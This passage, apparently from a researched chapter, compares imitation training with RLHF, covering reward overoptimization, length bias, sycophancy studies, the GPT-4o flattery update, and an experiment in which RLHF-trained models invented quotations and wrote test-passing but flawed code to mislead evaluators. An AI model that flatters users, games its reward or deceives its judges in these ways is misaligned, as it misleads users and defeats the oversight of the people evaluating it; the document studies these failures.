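LIMA shows that a model trained only by imitation can compete with an RLHF product, but the two had different base models, so the 65% doesn't measure the difference between the training methods. Zhou and colleagues didn't apply RLHF to LLaMA to see whether the result would beat LIMA. LIMA also resembles FeedME in that people's ratings selected many of the answers the model copied. Zhou and colleagues used only the top answer to each Stack Exchange question, and only if users' votes gave it a score of at least 10.

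*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenges the claim that fine-tuning is superficial. It compares models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The models trained on task examples did much better on that task. Fine-tuning can evidently do more than set a tone, but the result is not evidence against imitation, because both kinds of model learned by imitation.

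### Copying ChatGPT

A cheaper form of imitation was to copy another company's model, as Alpaca had done with text-davinci-003. Vicuna was an open chatbot that imitated ChatGPT, and its developers claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

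The copies did much worse on tests with known answers. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics Wikipedia covers.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation of ChatGPT made the models less accurate on factual questions, possibly because the conversational style didn't suit the test. Training on similar questions brought their accuracy much closer to ChatGPT's, but only on that kind of question. On tests of general knowledge and programming, training on more ChatGPT conversations helped little, while using a larger base model steadily improved results.

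The copies had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the best-trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83%. In one example, a copy answered a technical question about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowdworkers who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

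"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" is not evidence for RLHF, although people sometimes cite it that way. Gudibande and colleagues didn't train any models with RLHF, and they mention it as something that might have improved their copies. They agree with Zhou and colleagues that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. Their more troubling finding is that the copies' style impressed raters. LIMA's results also depended on crowdworkers, who might have been similarly impressed. If labelers can't see an error, a reward model trained on their choices can't learn to penalize it.

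### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Schulman's argument directly. To find out what a model knew, they asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each of a large set of factual questions many times, with different examples in the prompt and some randomness. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

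The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, its answers to other questions got worse, in a way that a simple formula describes well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here accuracy is a percentage, $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the examples are unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6%, which falls to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown half too.

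The damage was greatest when every fact in the training set was unknown. The table compares training sets that each contained only one kind of fact. The last column covers test questions that the model, when answering without added randomness, had always answered correctly before fine-tuning.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | After 50 epochs | After 50 epochs, on questions it had always got right |
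|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. This supports Schulman's account of how demonstrations can cause made-up answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from earlier work, in which learning a new fact makes the model more likely to give that fact's answer even in unrelated contexts. Ren and Sutherland had seen something similar when their models answered one question with the answer to another.

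But changes to imitation training can also help. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown facts in mixed datasets did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Removing those facts from the data also worked. The experiment included no reinforcement learning and no demonstrations of "I don't know", so it doesn't show whether RLHF would have done better.

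Demonstrations of "I don't know" might work well. The 2025 paper also summarizes research in which fine-tuned models, when asked about something unfamiliar, imitated how their training examples answered unfamiliar questions. If those examples say "I don't know", the model should learn to say so too. Developers would first have to test the model to find out which questions are unfamiliar to it, as Gekhman and colleagues did, but they wouldn't need a reward model.

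### SFT and RLHF on human preferences

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three methods on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters: SFT, using a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, and RLHF with PPO, using the same reward model. They tested all three on summarizing Reddit posts, with the human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 research, and on following general instructions. The reward models were trained on human preferences, but GPT-4 judged the results.

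RLHF beat SFT on both summarization and instruction following. The instruction result is more informative because RLHF improved on a model trained on fairly good examples. That SFT model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, while the summarization model was trained on summaries that Reddit users had written hastily. Best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries, as best-of-64 had in WebGPT, but did worse than RLHF on instructions.

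Kirk and colleagues also tested inputs unlike the training data. RLHF still gave better results than SFT on all of them, but whether it "generalizes better" depends on whether that means better results or a smaller drop in quality. Quality fell by about the same amount for all three methods when the models moved from Reddit posts to news articles, and also when they were given a moderately different set of instructions. RLHF held up much better only on the hardest set, which asked for several steps that built on each other.

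The reward model transferred well to news articles. It predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time for Reddit summaries and 71.6% for news summaries, where people also agreed less with one another. The SFT model's summaries got worse on news articles, but the reward model could still pick out the good ones, which fits the idea that judging is easier than writing.

RLHF made the model's summaries less varied. For each of 500 posts, the team generated 16 summaries and measured how similar they were in wording and meaning. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling, which also uses a reward model, didn't have this second effect, so the reward model can't be the whole cause. The models didn't differ meaningfully on a third measure, whether outputs contradicted one another,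 or in early tests on the longer answers to instructions.

A stronger KL penalty made the summaries of a given post even less varied, which counts against the earlier suggestion that the penalty preserves variety. But the loss isn't inevitable, since an extra reward for novelty in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised the variety of summaries by an average of 18% and 14% for two small Llama models. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. People who compared OpenAI's models in 2022 and 2023 had argued over the same distinction.

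Theoretical work provides less evidence on how RLHF compares with SFT. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much worse a policy can do on new data than on its training data. Under simplifying assumptions, including a linear reward model, four times as many examples halve that limit. The result explains why RLHF can generalize, but doesn't imply that it generalizes better than imitation.

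### How can a reward model help if it adds no information?

Suppose DPO and RLHF both start with the same 1,000 comparisons. RLHF's reward model may then score a million new answers, but no labeler has seen those answers. Every score is calculated from the original 1,000 judgments and the model that the team started with. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't increase the information it contains about its source. Training a reward model can therefore lose some of that information but can't add any, which raises the question of why anyone would train one.

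Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training through a reward model and training directly on preferences lead to the same policy if training works perfectly and the reward models and policies can represent the same preferences. This is because every policy implies a score for each answer, as in the derivation of DPO.

Then they tested it, again with Reddit summaries and human comparisons. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and DPO loss. One policy trained directly on the original comparisons. The other generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model chose the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. After the same number of training steps, the second policy had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already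 trained on the same comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues found that several common explanations don't fully account for this:

- A better KL penalty can't be the reason, because both versions used the same one.
- If the extra answers simply made training easier, still more of them should help further. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference.
- Reward models might cope better with varied data. But the reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.
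- Reward models do judge unfamiliar answers better than DPO policies do. But they were also better on familiar ones, and that needs explaining too.

They think the answer is that judging is easier to learn than writing. In a maze, a valid route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples are enough to learn to check for that. To learn the route itself from examples, you would need to see which way to turn at every junction. But once you can check routes, you can find a good one by trial and error, which takes computation but no more examples.

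Similarly, a policy that writes summaries is harder to learn than a reward model that scores them, even when the two networks are the same size. The reward model only has to score finished summaries, while the policy's probability for each possible first word must already reflect how good the summaries that begin with it could be.

The theorem about information is still true, but it doesn't determine how well a network learns from limited data. Many policies fit 1,000 comparisons, and most of them would do badly on new posts. DPO searches among all of them, while RLHF searches only among policies that do well under a fairly simple scoring rule. The reward model therefore adds an assumption that people's preferences are fairly simple, but no new information about people. If the assumption is correct, the right policy is in the smaller group that RLHF searches and is easier to find.

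If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. To test this, Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. A model can judge by ROUGE only if it has learned that summary, and then it can also reproduce it. The reward model gave no advantage in this test. Swamy and colleagues don't claim to have proved their explanation, but they found less evidence against it than against the alternatives.

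They also analyzed SPIN, a training method that treats demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. They proved that a simplified version of SPIN makes, on average, the same updates as SFT. Pushing down all of a model's answers equally has no net effect, because their probabilities must still add up to one. This limits the argument about learning from one's own mistakes, since a model's own answers are useful only if something separates the better ones from the worse.

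Both methods in the main experiment learned from comparisons, so the experiment is evidence for using a reward model and on-policy answers, but it doesn't test whether comparisons work better than demonstrations. The explanation would also apply to demonstrations, though. If judging is the easier skill to learn, developers should get more from the same amount of human data by training a judge first.

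### Puzzles and mathematics

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), whose title is the most quoted slogan in this debate, compares the two methods on a card game and a navigation task, both of which a program can check. In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. When they counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, models trained with reinforcement learning adapted and SFT models largely failed. However, reinforcement learning worked only after some SFT, which taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

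*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure and then mostly removed it, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. An SFT model trained to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved none of the puzzles when the instructions told it to use numbers instead. It solved 93% when the team scored its answers by the old words. The model could still play, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed during training.

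The remedy was to use different random words for the four moves in each training example. For harder puzzles, the team also added written-out reasoning to the demonstrations. These are the success rates of one of the two models they tested:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT with varied words | 91% | 89% | 9% |
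| SFT with varied words and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

This doesn't establish that SFT is better. The reinforcement learning baseline was sometimes weak. For example, the other model solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning. More importantly, the written-out reasoning came from a model the team had first trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, so SFT passed on what reinforcement learning had found.

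Reinforcement learning may also do less damage to a model's other abilities. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT made models forget more of their earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did, and that models whose outputs changed more also forgot more. Reinforcement learning trains on answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to stay closer to the original. Lin and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by adding to SFT a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did.

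Results from 2026 are mixed. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with SFT on finding the best explanation for a set of facts. With the same tasks and answer format, reinforcement learning beat SFT on every new task for one model and on 9 of 11 for another. Reinforcement learning also did better on legal texts in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026). However, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap for models that handle images. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) lists weaknesses in earlier comparisons, such as demonstrations of uneven quality, weak base models and starting models that had already been through alignment training.

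The amount of data also differed. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse elsewhere. However, reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem. The team therefore gave SFT more solutions:

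1. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had found during reinforcement learning, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks.
2. With another 98,000 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, it caught up.
3. With the same total, but 90% of solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, it did better than reinforcement learning.

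Surprisingly, copying wrong solutions helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many wrong solutions contain correct steps. They also found that larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and that these methods were useful on other tasks. In mathematics, at least, a model can apparently learn a lot without feedback on which of its answers are wrong.

Some of the original gap may have come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that usually offers ten options, the base model scored 9.2, the model trained with reinforcement learning 45.7, and the SFT model trained on the larger model's solutions 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so the SFT model was probably answering in a form that the grading program couldn't read. The 44.6-point difference between the two trained models on this task adds almost four points to the gap between their twelve-task averages.

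Most of the data in Hou and colleagues' best mixture, like Lin and colleagues' reasoning examples, came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. A second model could learn from that model's answers without going through reinforcement learning itself, much as DeepSeek and others do when they combine their specialist models. In both studies, a program could also check which answers were correct. No such program exists for wedding speeches, so a developer who wants good speeches for a model to imitate still needs people, or a model trained on their judgments, to choose them.

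## What training for approval did to the models, and whether imitation was safer

As OpenAI's summarization team optimized harder against its reward model, summary quality first rose and then fell. Collecting enough human comparisons to trace that curve in detail would have been too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges. Later experiments with human evaluators found problems that this setup leaves out.

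### Better, then worse

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and optimized policies against them. Scoring an answer with the gold model cost almost nothing, so the team could see where the smaller models' scores diverged from the gold scores.

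They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The starting policy scores 0 on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. For best-of-n sampling, $\beta d$ replaces $\beta \log d$.

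The fitted values depend on the reward model. The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, round numbers chosen only for illustration.

| KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 12.2 | About 0 |

The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer who watched only that score would think the policy at a divergence of 100 was the best so far, although its true quality is less than half the peak value.

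One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". When it chose among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model scored the tornado answer much higher than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single questions are noisy, and the gold score for this one recovered when the reward model chose among thousands of answers, but the average over many questions followed the curve.

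Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could move further from their starting point before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one's.

Gao and colleagues found that models trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

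Fresh comparisons look more promising. If a team replaces the reward model at regular intervals, dividing training into $k$ stages, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add together. In the example above, one replacement halfway to the peak would raise the final score from 1.79 to about 3.0. The actual gain may not match this exactly, but the prediction supports Anthropic's practice of retraining its assistant on new comparisons every week.

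Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on how much true quality any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence may not exceed $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In their simplified model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Suppose $p$ is 1% and a developer has 100,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then about 7.6, so the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and allowing a divergence of more than 7.6 doesn't raise it. Ten times as much data raises the limit to about 4.5. When Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of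 this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. More comparisons therefore allow more optimization, but each further step requires many more comparisons than the last.

All this assumes that the gold standard is right. Real labelers can prefer the worse answer, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't capture this second source of over-optimization.

### Longer answers

A reward model can easily learn to overvalue length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three public sets of comparisons: the human judgments from WebGPT, votes on technical questions at Stack Exchange, and conversations in which a model had been made to write better and worse replies. They grouped the answers by length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group.

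| Comparisons used | Average length before and after PPO | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. This reproduced nearly all of the improvement from ordinary PPO, even though the reward contained no information about what people like. On the WebGPT questions, language models acting as judges preferred the length-trained model's answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

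The judges responded to more than length. When the team sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, its win rate on the WebGPT questions was only 48%, even though these answers were longer than those of the policy trained for length. Removing the KL penalty from the length training also lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the policy has to add content to make its answers longer.

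The length bias was hard to fix. A stronger KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges liked the answers somewhat less. Balancing the comparisons so that long and short answers won equally often lowered the WebGPT reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so it had learned little besides length.

These models were small, the reward models were rather weak, and the judges may themselves have favored long answers. In OpenAI's more carefully labeled work on summaries, length had explained only about a third of the advantage over supervised training. But most of the evidence that RLHF beats imitation consists of win rates, and a win rate not adjusted for length could mostly reflect a preference for longer answers.

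### Agreeing with the user

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, for Llama 2.

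All five had learned from human feedback, so the team looked for the cause in the comparisons people had made. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's views. Agreeing with the user was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

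Claude 2's preference model also often favored sycophantic answers. For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues gave it a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the mistake and a truthful one. When the truthful answer was a bare correction, the model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time. It usually preferred a truthful answer that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic one 45% of the time. People also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

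Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence that RLHF makes models sycophantic, though for several years most researchers concluded that it does. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When they used the preference model from that stage to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

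Earlier tests of base models also gave conflicting results. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Someone who repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models found almost no sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers had been using "sycophancy" for two different behaviors. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to finished product, on multiple-choice questions.

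The first behavior is giving weight to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who is usually wrong. A good predictor of human text should do roughly this, because a professor's claim is usually a clue to the answer.

The second is abandoning an answer when the user objects without giving a reason. The base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. The fine-tuned models gave them up more often, even after SFT alone. Preference training with DPO then made one model family less likely to give in and another more likely. When the user named a different answer, the fine-tuned models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, and most switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain of their original answer.

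The most direct comparison of training stages is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026), which ran three sycophancy tests on every stage of three open models. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user on politics, philosophy or AI research, where 50% would be neutral. The advice test checks answers to personal questions for flattery and evasiveness. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

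| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
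| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began. The largest late increase, OLMo 3's jump from 81.8 to 93.5 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use human preferences. The base models' high pushback scores seem to contradict Yao and colleagues' findings, but the tests differ. Here the user argued back up to four times, with increasingly elaborate reasons.

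Human preferences may still contribute to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside each model that goes with sycophantic answers, and in all three sets of comparisons the preferred answers triggered it more strongly than the rejected ones. Much of the SFT data came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training, so the small models may have copied the habit from them. Outside researchers can't trace it further back because the companies don't release those models' intermediate stages or training data.

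The experiments show that imitation, as developers now practice it, does not keep a model free of sycophancy. They used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters in the table above, so the balance between training stages could differ in the largest models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product did involve approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May, the company said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

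OpenAI trains such updates with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. For this update it had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

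The new model did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide whether to release a model. It released the model because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

People in the trial apparently liked the new model, but their immediate approval was a poor measure of what was good for them. A more accurate reward model would not have helped with that, so the problem went beyond the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the reward model drifted away from what people like. Labelers who judge other people's conversations at least have no personal stake in hearing that a business plan is brilliant.

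### Too sure of its answers

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In a test on multiple-choice exam questions in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the base model's probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average, and the finished model's by about seven. Next-token training directly rewards calibration because it penalizes overconfident predictions. Scoring finished answers with a reward model does not have this effect.

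OpenAI compared only the base model and the finished one, so its test doesn't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused the damage. In the open models that Yao and colleagues tested, both stages contributed. Fine-tuning made the gap between a model's top answer and the next best two to twenty times larger, and much of the increase came during SFT. The finished models typically gave their top answer a probability of 89% or more, well above the share of questions they got right.

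Overconfidence can also hide sycophancy. If a model is nearly certain of an answer, a user's suggestion in the prompt may shift its probabilities as much as it did before the model became overconfident, without changing which answer is most likely. On a test that counts only changed answers, the model would then appear to have become harder to sway.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

Sycophantic and long-winded answers are easy to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes that RLHF makes harder to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

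The starting models had about 7 billion parameters and had learned by imitation, either from human answers and arguments or from correct programs. The team then trained them with PPO. For the reading task, it tried two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. For the programming task, it had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Its evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the team rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests.

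The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python and had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written what.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
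| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. A company relying on these evaluators would have concluded that training had improved all three models.

Both kinds of model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the imitation-trained ones did it clumsily, quoting irrelevant passages or starting out defending one answer and ending up defending the other. The optimized models argued consistently. When asked how free access to academic journals would affect publishers, one made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The optimized models also wrote programs that were harder to read and tended to pass the tests that evaluators thought of. One such program passed every check the evaluator ran but only 26.8%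 of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the imitation-trained model's program.

The team also tried a reward based on the true answers. The models then became more correct, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. So the problem came from what the rewards allowed, not from reinforcement learning itself. Two of the rewards were models of human judgment, which is what RLHF normally uses.

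These results may not generalize far, because the programming reward was a crude substitute for human judgment, the models were small, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. But many raters spend less than the three minutes these evaluators had, and stronger models would presumably argue better. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity and almost perfectly recognizes models deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on their own models.

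### Whether imitation is safer at equal usefulness

People who worry about advanced AI had expected something like this, and some of them concluded that developers should have stayed with imitation. They argued that a model trained to imitate at least stays close to what people write, whereas training for a high score will favor deceiving the judge if that scores highly.

A commenter under Paul Christiano's January 2023 defense of his RLHF research made a subtler version of this case. The commenter argued that a base model has learned roughly how likely things are in the world its training text came from, so its behavior is somewhat predictable. But fine-tuning away rude replies, for example, also changes whatever else the network associates with rudeness, and nobody knows what that is. He also feared that RLHF makes a model concentrate on playing characters with goals, who tend to want to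 go on existing. He and others hoped to get useful work from base models through careful prompting instead.

Christiano replied that the comparison is only fair between models that are equally useful. A base model that rambles like a random web page is harmless partly because it isn't much help. He thought the claim that RLHF is less safe at a given level of usefulness was "probably false", though he called the question complicated and said he was uncertain. He suspected that the difference was small and that only experiments could settle the question.

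Christiano also thought his critics were blaming the wrong stage of training. Nearly all the changes they described, such as the narrow answers of text-davinci-002, appear with supervised fine-tuning. Prompting a base model to be more useful can also reintroduce the danger, for example by asking it to continue a text written by a future superintelligence or to predict which action would lead to a certain result. He considered both much less safe than imitating demonstrations that people had written in a lab. But he granted that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce what people rate highly, even if that means harming the rater.

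Another commenter doubted that avoiding reinforcement learning would change much. If a developer samples many answers and trains on only the best, as OpenAI did with FeedME, the commenter argued, those will be the answers in which the model happened to play a capable, purposeful assistant, so imitating them leads to the same character. Gao and colleagues' results support this doubt, since they found that best-of-n sampling over-optimizes the score without changing the policy. Over-optimization depends on how strongly the process selects for the score, and supervised training on highly rated answers also selects for it, though less strongly.

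Wen and colleagues' experiment is probably the nearest thing to the test Christiano asked for. Their models were about as correct after RLHF as before, and so about equally useful in that narrow sense, but they misled people much more. This counts against his guess that the difference is small, at least when judges are in a hurry and can't easily check the answer. The results on sycophancy support his guess, because imitation had already produced most of it. Both findings make sense if the danger depends mainly on what judges can't see. Labelers comparing two pieces of advice can notice flattery and mark it down, as some evidently did. But when they can't find the bugs in a program, they can't penalize them, so training favors programs whose bugs are hard to find.

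### RLHF as Bayesian updating

In 2022 Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley offered a more reassuring view of RLHF, as a form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule revises a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which also leads to DPO, has the same form. The starting model is the prior, and the factor $e^{s/\beta}$, which grows with the score, corresponds to how well a possibility fits the evidence.

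On this view, a model trained by RLHF with a penalty is still an imitator. It writes what the starting model would write, given that the answer is a good one. An answer that the starting model would never produce stays impossible, and two answers with the same score keep their original probabilities relative to each other.

How reassuring this is depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model is ten times as likely to write a true account of the moon landing as a false one in which the astronauts jump as high as a house, but the reward model scores the false one a point higher.

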